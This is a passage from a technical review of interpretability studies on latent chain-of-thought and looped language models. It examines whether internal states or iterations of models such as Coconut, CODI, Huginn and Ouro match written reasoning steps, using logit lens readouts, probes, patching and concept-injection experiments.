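| Any known correct chain, with starting numbers allowed to come from the question | 93% | 65–71% |

The large jump in the last column occurs because three of the models' latent tokens show intermediate results but usually not the numbers used to compute them. In the running example, the tokens might show the 6 from 3×2 and the 2 from 6÷3, but not the 3 and 2 the model multiplied.

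The loosest criterion is easy to meet on short problems. If the model answers a two-step problem correctly and the starting numbers come from the question, only the first step's result has to appear, as any of ten candidates at any of several states. The success rate falls as chains get longer, from 99% with two steps to 38% with five for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2.

As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for chains from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of five such chains in only 2–8% of cases. Gold chains were found far more often, but this control may exaggerate the difference. The search first checks that a chain's final number is among the top ten candidates at the answer position. A gold chain automatically passes this check when the model is right, whereas a chain from another problem usually fails it, so the search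 stops before reaching any latent token. A harder control would use wrong chains that end in the right answer.

Some failures of the search also show how the model departs from the gold chain. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The gold chain takes four steps to find the total: 40−4=36, 36+40=76, 36+10=46 and 76+46=122. Coconut's states show 36, 46 and 122 but not 76. The model seems to have added all three people's crabs at once, which is correct and takes three steps instead of four. Its results again appear at states 1, 4 and 6. The model was trained with three pairs of latent tokens, and if it always works in three stages, it would have to merge steps whenever the written chain has more than three.

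The search can also find a gold chain that the model evidently didn't follow. In one problem, Bailey gets $5 a week for eight weeks and ends with $100, so she started with 100−40=60. Coconut answered 140, and its states show 40 followed by a much stronger 140, as if it had added 40 instead of subtracting it. But 60 was also among the lower-ranked candidates, so the search counted the gold chain as present. Across the four models, the search found a gold chain for 24–36% of wrong answers.

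### Checking a decoded step by changing the problem

A gold chain doesn't help explain an answer when nobody knows what the model did, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method, forward chaining, that builds a chain from the states themselves. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each state as a result and lists the calculations that could produce it from earlier results, numbers in the question or nearby candidates. It then tests each proposed step three times by changing a number in the question and checking whether the decoded result changes as the proposed calculation predicts.

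In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the number 10 comes in later. A latent token shows 17, which could be 22−5 or 5+22−10. The first calculation passed all three checks and the second passed one. That single pass is unsurprising because 5+x−10 always equals x−5, so both calculations predict the same new result if an experimenter changes only the 22. They predict different results if the experimenter changes only the 5 or only the 10.

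The results therefore depend on how strict the test is. On 460 suitable problems, forward chaining produced a fully verified chain for 93% of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2 when each step had to pass at least one of three checks. This fell to 84% when two checks were required and 67% when all three were. Incorrect answers had verified chains far less often, by up to 62 percentage points. Model size had no consistent effect. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 barely changed CODI's rate but lowered Coconut's by as much as 49 points.

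This is better evidence of a match in content than the backward search, because a number that equals the expected result by coincidence should not keep tracking it when the problem changes. But changing the question also changes any calculation outside the latent tokens, so the readout could follow the new numbers perfectly even if the answer came from that other calculation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call the evidence from their backward search "correlational rather than causal" and do not claim that the model uses the chains that either method finds.

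A test for a causal match would keep Carmen's question the same but change the 30 inside the latent tokens to another number, such as 50. If the match is causal, the answer should change to 90.

### Replacing an intermediate result in CODI

An earlier experiment that Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on came close to this test. It used CODI on Llama 3.2 and problems that always take three steps. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and then each member recruits 2 others: 3+5=8, 8×2=16, 8+16=24. The logit lens showed the first result at the third latent token and the second at the fifth. When the experimenters overwrote the fifth token with an average from problems with a different second result, the model gave the answer implied by the new value much more often than when they inserted a random vector. It did not do this consistently, and the unchanged question still implied the original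 answer. Overwriting the token with an average from other problems with the same second result did not reduce accuracy.

This is evidence of a causal match for individual results, but the results don't pair one to one with the latent tokens. Two of the six latent tokens carry the first two results, and the model computes the third only when it answers.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, traced CODI through a more controlled task, in which each step multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1, and keeps only the remainder after division by 50:

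s_1 = x_1, and s_t = s_{t−1} × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

Liang and Pan trained a three-layer CODI model with six latent tokens on arithmetic problems in which each new value depends on the one before it, so the written chain has only one natural order. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, for example, the intermediate value s_2 is 6×9+1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the answer is 5×4+1 = 21.

In this two-step version, the result of one written step, s_2, could be read from all six latent tokens. The logit lens gave it an average probability of 36–71% at each token, and a trained probe recovered it almost perfectly.

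Interventions identified a smaller set of positions that affected the answer. Liang and Pan ran a problem with the second input changed, then copied in states from the original run to see which ones restored the original answer. Copying the state at the marker just before the latent tokens restored it in every case when done after the second layer. Copying the first latent token restored it in about 80% of cases and copying the second in about 70%, but copying later ones had no effect.

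Much of the difference probably arises because each of CODI's latent tokens feeds into the next, so restoring an early one also corrects the later ones. Restoring the fifth leaves the wrong value in the first four, where the answer position can still access it. Another experiment supports this explanation. When Liang and Pan cut the answer position off from all the latent tokens and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%, and reconnecting any one of the first four latent tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy. The third and fourth tokens therefore hold a usable copy of s_2, even though patching them individually had no effect. The fifth and sixth hold a decodable copy, but the model apparently cannot use that copy alone.

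When Liang and Pan changed the last input, the 4, restoring the latent tokens never recovered the original answer, but restoring the answer position did. The latent tokens therefore supply s_2 rather than the final result, and the model combines s_2 with the last input at the answer position.

This also helps interpret another of their tests, in which they swapped states between problems that had the same last input but different values of s_2. The swap changed the answer mainly at the marker and the first two latent tokens. That result alone doesn't show that the swap moved s_2. It could have moved the second problem's finished answer, which is the same number the written steps predict because the problems share a last input. But a finished answer in the latent tokens would have survived the change to the last input, and none did. So the swap must have moved s_2, or the first two inputs,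 from which s_2 is computed.

### What happens with longer calculations

When a calculation had three steps, Liang and Pan could still decode both intermediate values from CODI's latent tokens. With four or more steps, they could reliably decode only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, even when the calculation had 31 steps. The written chain that CODI learned from listed every value. Giving the model between one and twenty latent tokens didn't make the missing values decodable, so the six-token limit was not the only obstacle.

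Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each step loses. When only the remainder after division by 50 is kept, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns 3, 8, 13 and seven other values into 31. After that step, it no longer matters which of the ten values came before. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose some information in this way. In a long calculation, fewer than one further step on average follows the last step that loses information. A model can therefore often find the answer from a rough summary of the early inputs and the details of the last few.

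If the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no step loses information, and the answer depends on every input. If the explanation is right, a shortcut through the last few values should then stop working. CODI's accuracy dropped sharply with prime divisors, and the last intermediate value disappeared from the readouts. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task without arithmetic, where they could directly set how many operations lose information.

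Their account fits these synthetic tasks well, but ordinary word problems are rarely structured so cleanly. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) still treats the reasons for compression and shortcuts in latent reasoning as an open question.

As with looped transformers, a model can correctly solve a 31-step problem without 31 legible internal steps, even if it learned from a chain of thought that included all 31.

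### Whether influence passes from one step to the next

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, asked whether latent tokens influence one another in sequence. They set latent tokens to zero one at a time and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed in 10–20% of cases or more for several models, and zeroing one of the middle tokens often had the largest effect. On everyday-knowledge questions, the rate was mostly below 10%.

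They then disturbed step t and made the model answer early, at a later step s. Their measure of influence is the average shift in the probabilities p that the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer position:

W_{t,s} = average KL(p at step s, undisturbed ‖ p at step s, after disturbing step t)

KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In models that wrote their reasoning, the strongest influence usually went from each step to the next. In Coconut and CODI, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early token straight to the last one.

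Zeroing a latent token tests the causal order of the steps but not their content, because it doesn't substitute another number whose effects could be predicted. Influence that skips a step can also be consistent with the written chain. In Carmen's problem, the second result, 40, doesn't depend on the first, 30, and both go directly into the third. A latent process that followed the gold chain exactly would therefore show influence skipping from the first result to the third. The finding is still informative because influence was much more local in written reasoning on the same dataset.

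### The same patterns in models without latent recurrence

Decodable steps would be stronger evidence for a latent-reasoning mechanism if they appeared only in models that had it. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) built controls to check this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Their main control, Pause-as-thought, is trained in the same stages as Coconut but puts fixed, learned tokens in the latent positions instead of feeding back its own hidden states. A second control keeps Coconut's feedback but disrupts the order of the training stages.

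On ProsQA, the pause model showed the supposed signs of a search as well as Coconut did. As the number of latent positions grew, probability moved towards words that led to the answer. On GPT-2, this pattern reversed in the model with disrupted training stages, even though that model still fed back its hidden states. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training stages than on the feedback.

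On arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues measured how often a latent position decoded to any intermediate result in the gold chain, and this happened more often in the pause model than in CODI. They also measured whether latent position t decoded to the result of written step t, the strictest test in these papers of a one-to-one match in content. Agreement fell steeply at later steps in every model. Part of that fall may come from spacing, since a solution can have its results in the right order but at the wrong positions, as Coconut's does for Carmen's problem. The fall is still evidence against reading the t-th latent position as the t-th step.

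The next table gives accuracy for the GPT-2 models with their latent positions and with those positions removed.

| Model | ProsQA | Without latent positions | Arithmetic | Without latent positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disrupted stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

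The pause model's latent positions were more legible than CODI's on arithmetic, but removing them lowered its score by only 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI. Removing the latent tokens from the Coconut model with disrupted stages raised accuracy by 8 points, so the contents of those tokens were hurting its performance. Legibility is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model depends on its latent steps. Dependence also varies with the base model. On Llama 3.2, removing the latent positions lowered the pause model's arithmetic score from 26.8% to 3.9%.

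These controls show that decoded numbers can appear without the mechanism that researchers had used them to demonstrate, so the evidence for that mechanism has to come from interventions. The controls do not rule out a causal role for the numbers decoded from Coconut or CODI.

### Steering answers through the latent tokens

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* concludes more optimistically that latent tokens are compressed and faithful encodings of the written steps. To test for a match in content, Chang, Bai and colleagues averaged a small block of latent tokens for each written step and trained a linear map from this average to the hidden state at the end of that step in written reasoning. The map brought the averages much closer to the hidden states. They chose the blocks by a rule of thumb to avoid assuming a one-to-one pairing, so the result cannot establish one. When they applied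 the model's output layer to the averages, the top token was correct 38% of the time.

Their interventions give a mixed picture of how much the latent tokens control:

| Change to the latent tokens or text | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent tokens | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first latent token | 8.7% |
| Turn an early token towards a state that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early token in the direction that makes the correct answer likelier | 24.1% |
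| Insert all latent tokens from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

A small edit to one early token changed more answers than removing every token did. This is possible because the experimenters calculate which direction will raise the correct answer's probability and move the token that way. The result shows that an early latent token can affect the answer, which is necessary for a match in cause. It is far from sufficient, because the experiment doesn't change a decoded step and check whether the consequences follow.

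The transplants are the more natural test of whether the tokens hold a solution. Inserting another problem's written reasoning nearly always changed the answer, but inserting its latent tokens hardly ever did. Chang and colleagues still describe the latent transplants as successful "plan transfer", because probability moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, against 30.0% for text. If a meaningless change is equally likely to move probability towards or away from that answer, 48.3% is about what chance would give.

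They also used what they had learned to adjust latent tokens while models solved new problems. Across three models of three to eight billion parameters and three sets of mathematical problems, every type of adjustment raised accuracy, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain on GSM8K was from 50.4% to 52.2%, or about 24 more correct answers, for Coconut on an eight-billion-parameter model. These gains suggest that the directions they found are somehow connected to correct reasoning. The gains do not depend on any particular latent token standing for a particular written step.

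### Why a legible step can have little effect

In Coconut and CODI, later positions can still attend to the original question, so a number decoded from a latent token may not be the only copy. For example, a model may compute 30 for Carmen's crosswords both in its latent tokens and while it processes the question. Overwriting one copy would then leave the other intact.

Aswal and colleagues measured how the influence is divided by running each model on one problem, copying in selected states from its run on another, and calculating how much of the second problem's output this recovered. On ProsQA, copying the question's states recovered most of it, while copying the latent tokens recovered none. On arithmetic with GPT-2, copying any single latent token had a small effect, but copying all of them together had the strongest effect of any group of positions in Coconut and CODI. The relevant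 information there seems to be spread over several tokens, so it is hard to test one written step by changing one position. Because the experiment copies whole states, it doesn't show that the decoded numbers cause the effect.

Strongly amplifying a state that the model doesn't normally need can still change its answer. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each latent token to which the training loss was most sensitive. Deleting these directions on ProsQA left accuracy unchanged, but strongly amplifying them changed the answers of the pause and Coconut models more often than amplifying random directions did. Some of the amplified values were up to 100 times their normal size, far outside the range the model would produce itself.

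Two readouts of the same latent state can also disagree. Li and colleagues examined yes-or-no questions that a model sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no". When they scored both answers in the model's usual answer format, one answer dominated from the first latent tokens. When they instead fed each latent state into a separate prompt and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", both answers kept substantial support until the last step. The choice of readout therefore determines whether the model appears to settle on an answer early and merely carry it through the later latent tokens, or to remain undecided for most of its latent reasoning.

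## What iterations do in looped language models trained without written steps

RELAY and LOTUS match internal steps to written ones because their training rewards the match. Other looped language models learned mainly from ordinary text, and nobody assigned reasoning steps to their iterations. If these models still performed one reasoning step per iteration, the match would result from looping itself, and researchers would not have to train for it.

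### Huginn and Ouro

Most of the research is on two models, Huginn and Ouro. Both run their entire loop for each token they write, so the number of iterations is separate from the number of written tokens.

| | Huginn | Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 1.4 or 2.6 billion |
| Layers in the loop | 4, with 2 more before it and 2 after | All 24 or 48 |
| Iterations per token in training | Random, 32 on average | 4 |
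| Access to the prompt | Re-read at every iteration | Carried in the state |
| Predictions that training scores | After the last iteration | After every iteration |

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro, which they trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight iterations and reduced them to four because training became unstable, so the number has nothing to do with how many steps a problem takes. The output layer makes a prediction after every iteration, and a small exit gate estimates the probability p(t) that the model should stop after iteration t. For each token, the loss is

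L = Σ_t p(t) ℓ_t − β H(p)

Here ℓ_t is the penalty for a poor prediction after iteration t. H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, and rewarding it keeps the gate from always stopping at the last iteration.

Every ℓ_t has the same target, the next token. If Ouro has to complete "3×2+6÷3=" with a single token, training pushes all four iterations towards "8" rather than the intermediate step "6+6÷3". RELAY, by contrast, gives each iteration a different round as its target. Huginn's training scores only the final output, so it guides the intermediate iterations even less than Ouro's does.

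### Looking for an intermediate result in Huginn

A model that writes out its reasoning can spread the steps over its text, leaving few for the loop. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore told Huginn to give only the answer and showed it four examples of direct answers. They tested it on 2,000 problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9+8)×2, and ran 16 iterations per token. Huginn answered only 19% correctly.

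They selected 67 correctly answered problems in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2×3+1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn multiplied in one iteration and added in a later one, "6" should rise in the ranking of likely tokens before "7" does.

The intermediate and final results both rose quickly in rank in the first few iterations, with the final result generally ranked higher. Their order reversed at around iteration 6 in most problems. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer then, but they did not investigate further.

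Their findings also depend heavily on the readout. They compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which passes a state through Huginn's last two layers before applying the output layer. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens produced digits, while the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". A number that seems absent from Huginn's state may therefore appear with another readout or one layer later.

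The problems are also a weak test of whether Huginn does the operations in order. It might do both within one iteration, in which case comparing states once per iteration would miss the sequence, or it might recall the answer to such a small sum. Lu and colleagues say their results don't rule out hidden steps that their tools cannot detect.

Their accuracy results don't depend on any readout. On GSM8K, Huginn scored 3.11% with 4 iterations and 4.93% with 32, a difference of about 24 questions out of 1,319. Raising the number of iterations to as many as 256 didn't improve the score further. When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, it scored 24.87% under strict grading and 38.13% under more flexible grading. Nearly all the similar problems that Fan and colleagues used to train LOTUS can be solved in six steps or fewer, so 32 iterations would have been enough if each could replace a written step.

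### Repeating cycles

Part of the reason may be that Huginn's later iterations mostly repeat what earlier ones did. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) gave GSM8K questions to the looped models Huginn, Ouro and Parcae, and to a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. They measured how far each layer's state was from its state at iteration 128. In every model except Ouro, this distance soon became very small.

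The state can still change from layer to layer after the loop has settled. Suppose that the block has two layers, A and B. If A turns state X into Y and B turns Y back into X, every further iteration goes through the same two states:

X → Y → X → Y → X

Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. A model that has reached one cannot take new reasoning steps, however many more iterations it runs, but it could have taken one step per iteration before then. In Huginn, probes on hidden states got better at answering multiple-choice science questions for about ten iterations and then stopped improving.

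Ouro's state keeps drifting, but the drift doesn't give the model useful extra steps. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the larger Ouro model, further trained on written reasoning, scored 76.4% on olympiad problems with four iterations but 39.3% with eight.

Blayney and colleagues also compared the computation inside an iteration with that of an ordinary transformer. An ordinary transformer tends to mix information between tokens in its early layers, build its most useful general representations in the middle, and refine its next-token prediction near the end. Ouro and Parcae go through a similar full sequence in every iteration. The converted Llama model has separate layers before and after its loop, so its loop repeats only the middle part of the sequence. Huginn's mixing pattern doesn't resemble that of any ordinary model in the comparison.

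In Ouro, an iteration is more like a complete pass through a network than a small section of one. This is compatible with one reasoning step per iteration, since a loop that carried out the next operation each time would also repeat the same processing, but on a different expression. The stages describe the kind of processing in an iteration but not its content, so they don't establish whether each iteration matches a written step.

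### When the next token is settled

Olszowiec and colleagues looked at the content more directly, through the models' predictions. For each token in the answers written by eight looped models, they found the earliest iteration after which the top candidate never changed. The table averages the results over mathematics problems, simple arithmetic, and harmful and harmless requests.

| Models | Tokens settled at iteration 1 | Later progress |
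|---|---|---|
| Four versions of Ouro, Parcae, Rec-OLMo | 76–89% | 90% by iteration 2 or 3 on most datasets |
| LoopUS | 33% | 96% by iteration 2 |
| Huginn | 33% | 90% only by iteration 8–11 of 16 |

In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73–88% of the total change in the output probabilities came after the top token had stopped changing. The later iterations mostly raised the probability of a token that was already the most likely.

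These averages include every word and symbol in the answer, most of which need little reasoning. In the running example, the written solution "6+6÷3=6+2=8" has 11 tokens. Three are new results (the first 6, the 2 and the 8), and the other eight are copied numbers or symbols. Even if each new result took all four iterations, the other eight tokens, or 73%, could settle at the first. A figure of 76–89% is therefore compatible with step-by-step computation on the few tokens that need it.

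Ouro's accuracy suggests that later iterations matter for some tokens. The smaller reasoning-trained version scored 2.2% on olympiad problems with one iteration per token, 59.7% with two and 71.6% with four. A few wrong tokens can make a long solution fail, so a model can depend on its later iterations even if most of its tokens settle at the first.

Huginn progresses more slowly per iteration partly because each of its iterations has only four layers. Eight to eleven of them amount to 32–44 layers, while a single iteration of Ouro has 24 or 48. But iteration size can't be the whole explanation, because Rec-OLMo has a six-layer loop with eight layers outside it, and most of its tokens still settle at the first iteration.

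If models used their iterations for reasoning steps, their predictions should keep changing for longer on harder problems. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no such effect. The number of times the top token changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. The exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where the number rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the operands grew from one digit to three. The models could write longer solutions to harder problems, so they may have written out the additional steps in the text.

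### What passes from one iteration to the next

To find out which concepts are present at each iteration, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, treated every pass through a layer as a separate layer of one long network. They then fitted Jacobian lenses that end at different iterations. Three prompts show how the contents of Ouro's larger version develop:

- **The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands.** "Paris" is already the top candidate at the end of iteration 1, and it stays there.
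- **The currency of the country shaped like a boot.** Iteration 1 contains "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appears in iteration 2 and remains.
- **47+38.** The state at the end of iteration 2 yields "eighty", but the full answer doesn't settle in the middle layers until iteration 4.

The iterations on the boot riddle come closest to matching a written solution, which would name Italy before its currency. The match is poor in the other two cases. The Eiffel Tower question also takes two written steps, but its answer is available after one iteration. For the addition, a person would probably write 7+8=15 and 40+30=70, whereas "eighty" is a rough version of the answer that later iterations refine. Harder questions seem to take more iterations in these examples, although three prompts can't establish a general rule.

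#### Ouro rebuilds its content in every iteration

The lens can follow "Italy" from the middle layers to the end of one Ouro iteration but not into the next, even though both iterations contain the concept. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires each iteration to end in a state from which the output layer can predict the next token. The model therefore decodes its internal concepts into that format, and the next iteration encodes them again.

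Blayney and colleagues found a similar pattern with the logit lens. The early layers of Ouro's later iterations move the state away from the next-token format, and the final layers bring it back. Wang and Reid conclude that the boundary destroys the concept's original representation. But the Jacobian lens is an average linear map, so it could miss information that crosses the boundary in a way that varies from prompt to prompt.

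An intervention can test whether later iterations use the decoded concept. Wang and Reid chose prompts whose answers depend on an intermediate concept, such as a country, and swapped its lens direction for another concept's. They counted how often the answer changed to the one the new concept implies.

| Iterations of Ouro in which they made the exchange | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
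| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |

The same exchange changed 42% of answers in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, so 38% is close to what the method achieves without a loop.

After a single edit, Ouro usually doesn't show a match in cause. When an edit in iteration 2 failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of that iteration but fell to 44th by the end of iteration 4, and the original answer returned to the top. The later iterations evidently recomputed the original concept, presumably from the states at the prompt's token positions, which the edit hadn't changed. Edits in iteration 4 failed instead because the original answer was already at the top and the new one typically rose only to 11th.

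Ouro's early iterations still matter. Removing one concept's direction in iteration 2 left all 42 originally correct answers correct, but removing the ten directions that best described the state left only 6 correct. Removing ten random directions did little harm. Later iterations can make up for one missing concept, but usually not for the loss of most of what iteration 2 represents.

#### Huginn keeps going back to the prompt

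Huginn has no such boundary, and a concept can stay readable through all 16 iterations. For the capital of "the country famous for sushi", lenses fitted to different parts of the loop found "Tokyo" from iteration 2 or 3 until the end, though each lens worked only for the one or two iterations before its endpoint.

Two experiments by Wang and Reid suggest that the state doesn't store the concept for long. In the first, they weakened the copy of the prompt that Huginn receives at every iteration. Cutting it to a quarter of its strength for only the last four iterations changed the next token for all eight prompts. In the second, they replaced the prompt partway through the loop with one that differed by a single word. The answer changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the replacement came at iteration 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the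 new one ranked near the top within about four.

Huginn therefore computes the answer to these questions repeatedly from the prompt. If it instead worked through a chain with one step per iteration, iteration 13 would build on the results of the first twelve, and replacing the prompt that late would leave too few iterations for a new twelve-step solution. But these questions require only one or two facts, so the experiment doesn't show how Huginn would handle a long calculation.

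Edits to Huginn's state are equally short-lived. Exchanging a concept once, shortly before the end of the loop, worked exactly as well as exchanging it at three points, but exchanging it only at the second of those three points worked just 3% of the time. The highest success rate was only 13%, partly because Huginn answered only 44% of the original questions correctly.

#### Reporting an inserted concept

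Wang and Reid also inserted concepts unrelated to what the models were computing and checked whether the models could report them. Ouro's top answer named the inserted concept 31% of the time. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100 tokens. When they instead replaced a word that the model was already about to output, the new word reached Huginn's top five candidates 98% of the time and Ouro's 80% of the time.

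Wang and Reid connect the first result with Ouro's training, which applies the output layer after every iteration. Huginn and Ouro also differ in size, design and data, so two models are not enough to confirm this explanation.

In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) inserted 50 concepts into different iterations of Ouro, which they ran for up to eight iterations, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Ouro identified the concept mainly when it was inserted in the last iteration. Wang and Reid's finding that later iterations undo earlier edits could explain this. The result also limits what a model's reports could reveal about its loop, since Ouro's answers to such questions barely reflect what was in its earlier iterations.

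### Ouro's claim to be more faithful than written reasoning

Zhu and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion about Ouro. They argue that its iterations follow its final answer more closely than written reasoning does and form a "causally faithful" record of how the model reached that answer. By their definition, a faithful process must be procedurally correct, and changing an intermediate step must change the answer accordingly. They write that they could not manipulate Ouro's hidden reasoning, so they looked for indirect evidence.

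Zhu and colleagues used pairs of questions from Quora and asked whether the two questions in each pair had the same meaning. Many pairs are ambiguous, such as "How do we prepare for Union Public Service Commission?" and "How do I prepare for civil service?" They reasoned that if a model had already chosen its answer and was only justifying it, the answer should stay the same throughout the process.

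They tested written reasoning with Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A linear probe could predict the model's eventual answer with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that the model's written reasoning had almost no effect on the answer.

Zhu and colleagues compared the answers that the smaller version of Ouro would give after each iteration. On 1,000 pairs, iterations 2 and 3 gave the same answer 551 times, and iterations 2 and 4 did so 361 times. The state at the end of one iteration also didn't reliably predict the answer after the next. They take this as evidence that the iterations contribute to the decision.

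The results show that Ouro's provisional answers change. But agreement of 36.1% is surprisingly low for a yes-or-no question, since random guesses split evenly between the two answers would agree about half the time. A general shift from one answer to the other could produce such a figure. For example, if Ouro's answers were "yes" for 80% of pairs at iteration 2 and 27% at iteration 4, with no other connection between them, they would agree on 0.80 × 0.27 + 0.20 × 0.73 = 36% of pairs. The agreement counts alone can't show whether Ouro's answers shifted in this general way or Ouro carefully reconsidered each pair.

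The comparison with Qwen also involves two different processes. Zhu and colleagues tested whether hundreds of written tokens changed Qwen's answer, whereas for Ouro they tested whether further layers changed the answer while the model computed a single token. They found that Ouro's answer becomes predictable within an iteration much as the answer does across the layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary model that doesn't write out its reasoning. A closer comparison would apply the Qwen test to the version of Ouro that writes out its reasoning, before and after it writes it.

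In one sense, Ouro's hidden states are also certain to cause its answer. Ouro is a carry loop, so anything later iterations receive must pass through the state, whatever it contains. Zhu and colleagues treat the text decoded from each iteration as a faithful snapshot of this process. In the Quora test, however, that text is only a provisional "yes" or "no", so a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

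Wang and Reid later made the kind of intervention that Zhu and colleagues could not, though on the larger Ouro model and with different questions. Changing the decoded concept in iteration 2 altered the answer as expected only 21% of the time. Ouro's iterations clearly perform some of the computation, but by Zhu and colleagues' counterfactual standard, the decoded content does not reliably predict what the model does next.

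Chen and colleagues compared Ouro's stated judgments with what linear probes could read from its internal states. They asked Ouro whether answers to mathematics problems were correct and whether responses to other requests were safe, and they trained the probes to make the same judgments. With more iterations, Ouro's stated judgments generally became more accurate, which narrowed the gap with the probes. The gap also narrowed because the probes slowly became less accurate. If this means the states are becoming harder to read, the narrower gap is less reassuring.

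### Small models whose iterations follow a chain

In small models that learn a single kind of multi-step problem, iterations sometimes follow the problem's steps even though the models aren't explicitly trained to do this. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained looped transformers on networks of invented facts. The questions resemble "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", which takes two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. Training on these questions did not include the intermediate answers.

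After training, the logit lens showed the intermediate name before the final one in a model with two iterations, as the written steps would suggest. Early in training, the model answered its training questions correctly while the intermediate name was not reliably readable, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Later, the name became readable and the model could answer new questions. Much later, it could combine facts that it had learned only individually, never as part of a multi-hop question. On questions that required combining these facts, an ordinary eight-layer transformer with the same amount of computation often found the intermediate name but never learned to complete the second hop.

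With longer chains, the number of hops a model could handle grew with the number of iterations, but not one for one. A model trained with six iterations learned to answer questions of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight reached 16, so both must have averaged at least two hops per iteration. When Kohli and colleagues ran the trained models for more iterations, the first reached 17 hops and the second 24. The gains eventually stopped because running the loop for too long made the correct answer less certain.

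Kohli and colleagues did not decode every hop in these longer chains, so the models may have combined several facts in parallel. Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of Ouro could do this, much as Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer does to find paths.

The clearest case of one hop per iteration still comes from Sesodia and colleagues, whose models followed links around a circle of 16 nodes. Looping itself seems to encourage this pattern. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer they trained on the same task, no node after the starting point could be decoded from the first 25 layers on four-hop questions, and all four became decodable between layers 26 and 30. In a looped model with the same total depth, the nodes became decodable gradually over several iterations.

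The looped models could also take the sequential route when a shorter one existed. On a circle of 16 nodes, moving 12 hops forward leads to the same place as moving 4 hops back. A model with 16 iterations still went through the forward hops one by one.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest two reasons why Lu and colleagues found so little of this in Huginn. One is that Lu and colleagues used no trained probes, so they could have missed steps that were present in another format. In Sesodia and colleagues' own models, linear probes could usually find the successive nodes, but the logit lens followed every hop in only one training run for each number of iterations.

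The other reason is that the models were trained differently. Each of Sesodia and colleagues' models always ran the same number of iterations, and the number of hops per iteration adapted to it. Huginn's number of iterations varied during training, and training adjusted only the last eight. Sesodia and colleagues' task also had one correct node at every hop and included questions of every length from 1 to 15, and they don't claim that the pattern would form without these conditions. Ordinary text rarely provides them, and a language model trained on it can also learn to write down its intermediate steps.

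## Evidence from inside ordinary language models that write their reasoning

Most language models have no loop, so the internal computation that matches a written step is the forward pass, or series of passes, that produces it. The written text is input to every later pass, but as with latent tokens, information from the problem can also reach the answer without going through it.

### One update per written token

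The clearest positive case comes from very small models. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with two layers, each with one attention head, on tasks that update a running value once per input:

s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t)

In their parity task, the inputs x_t are 0s and 1s, and the state s_t is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. After the inputs comes an end marker, and then the model writes every state as one token. For the inputs 1 0 1 1, it should write 1 1 0 1:

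| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the model has written two states and needs the third. Its latest token is the 1 at position 7. The forward pass then works as follows:

1. The first attention head finds the end marker and copies its position, 5, to the current token, which already carries its own position, 7.
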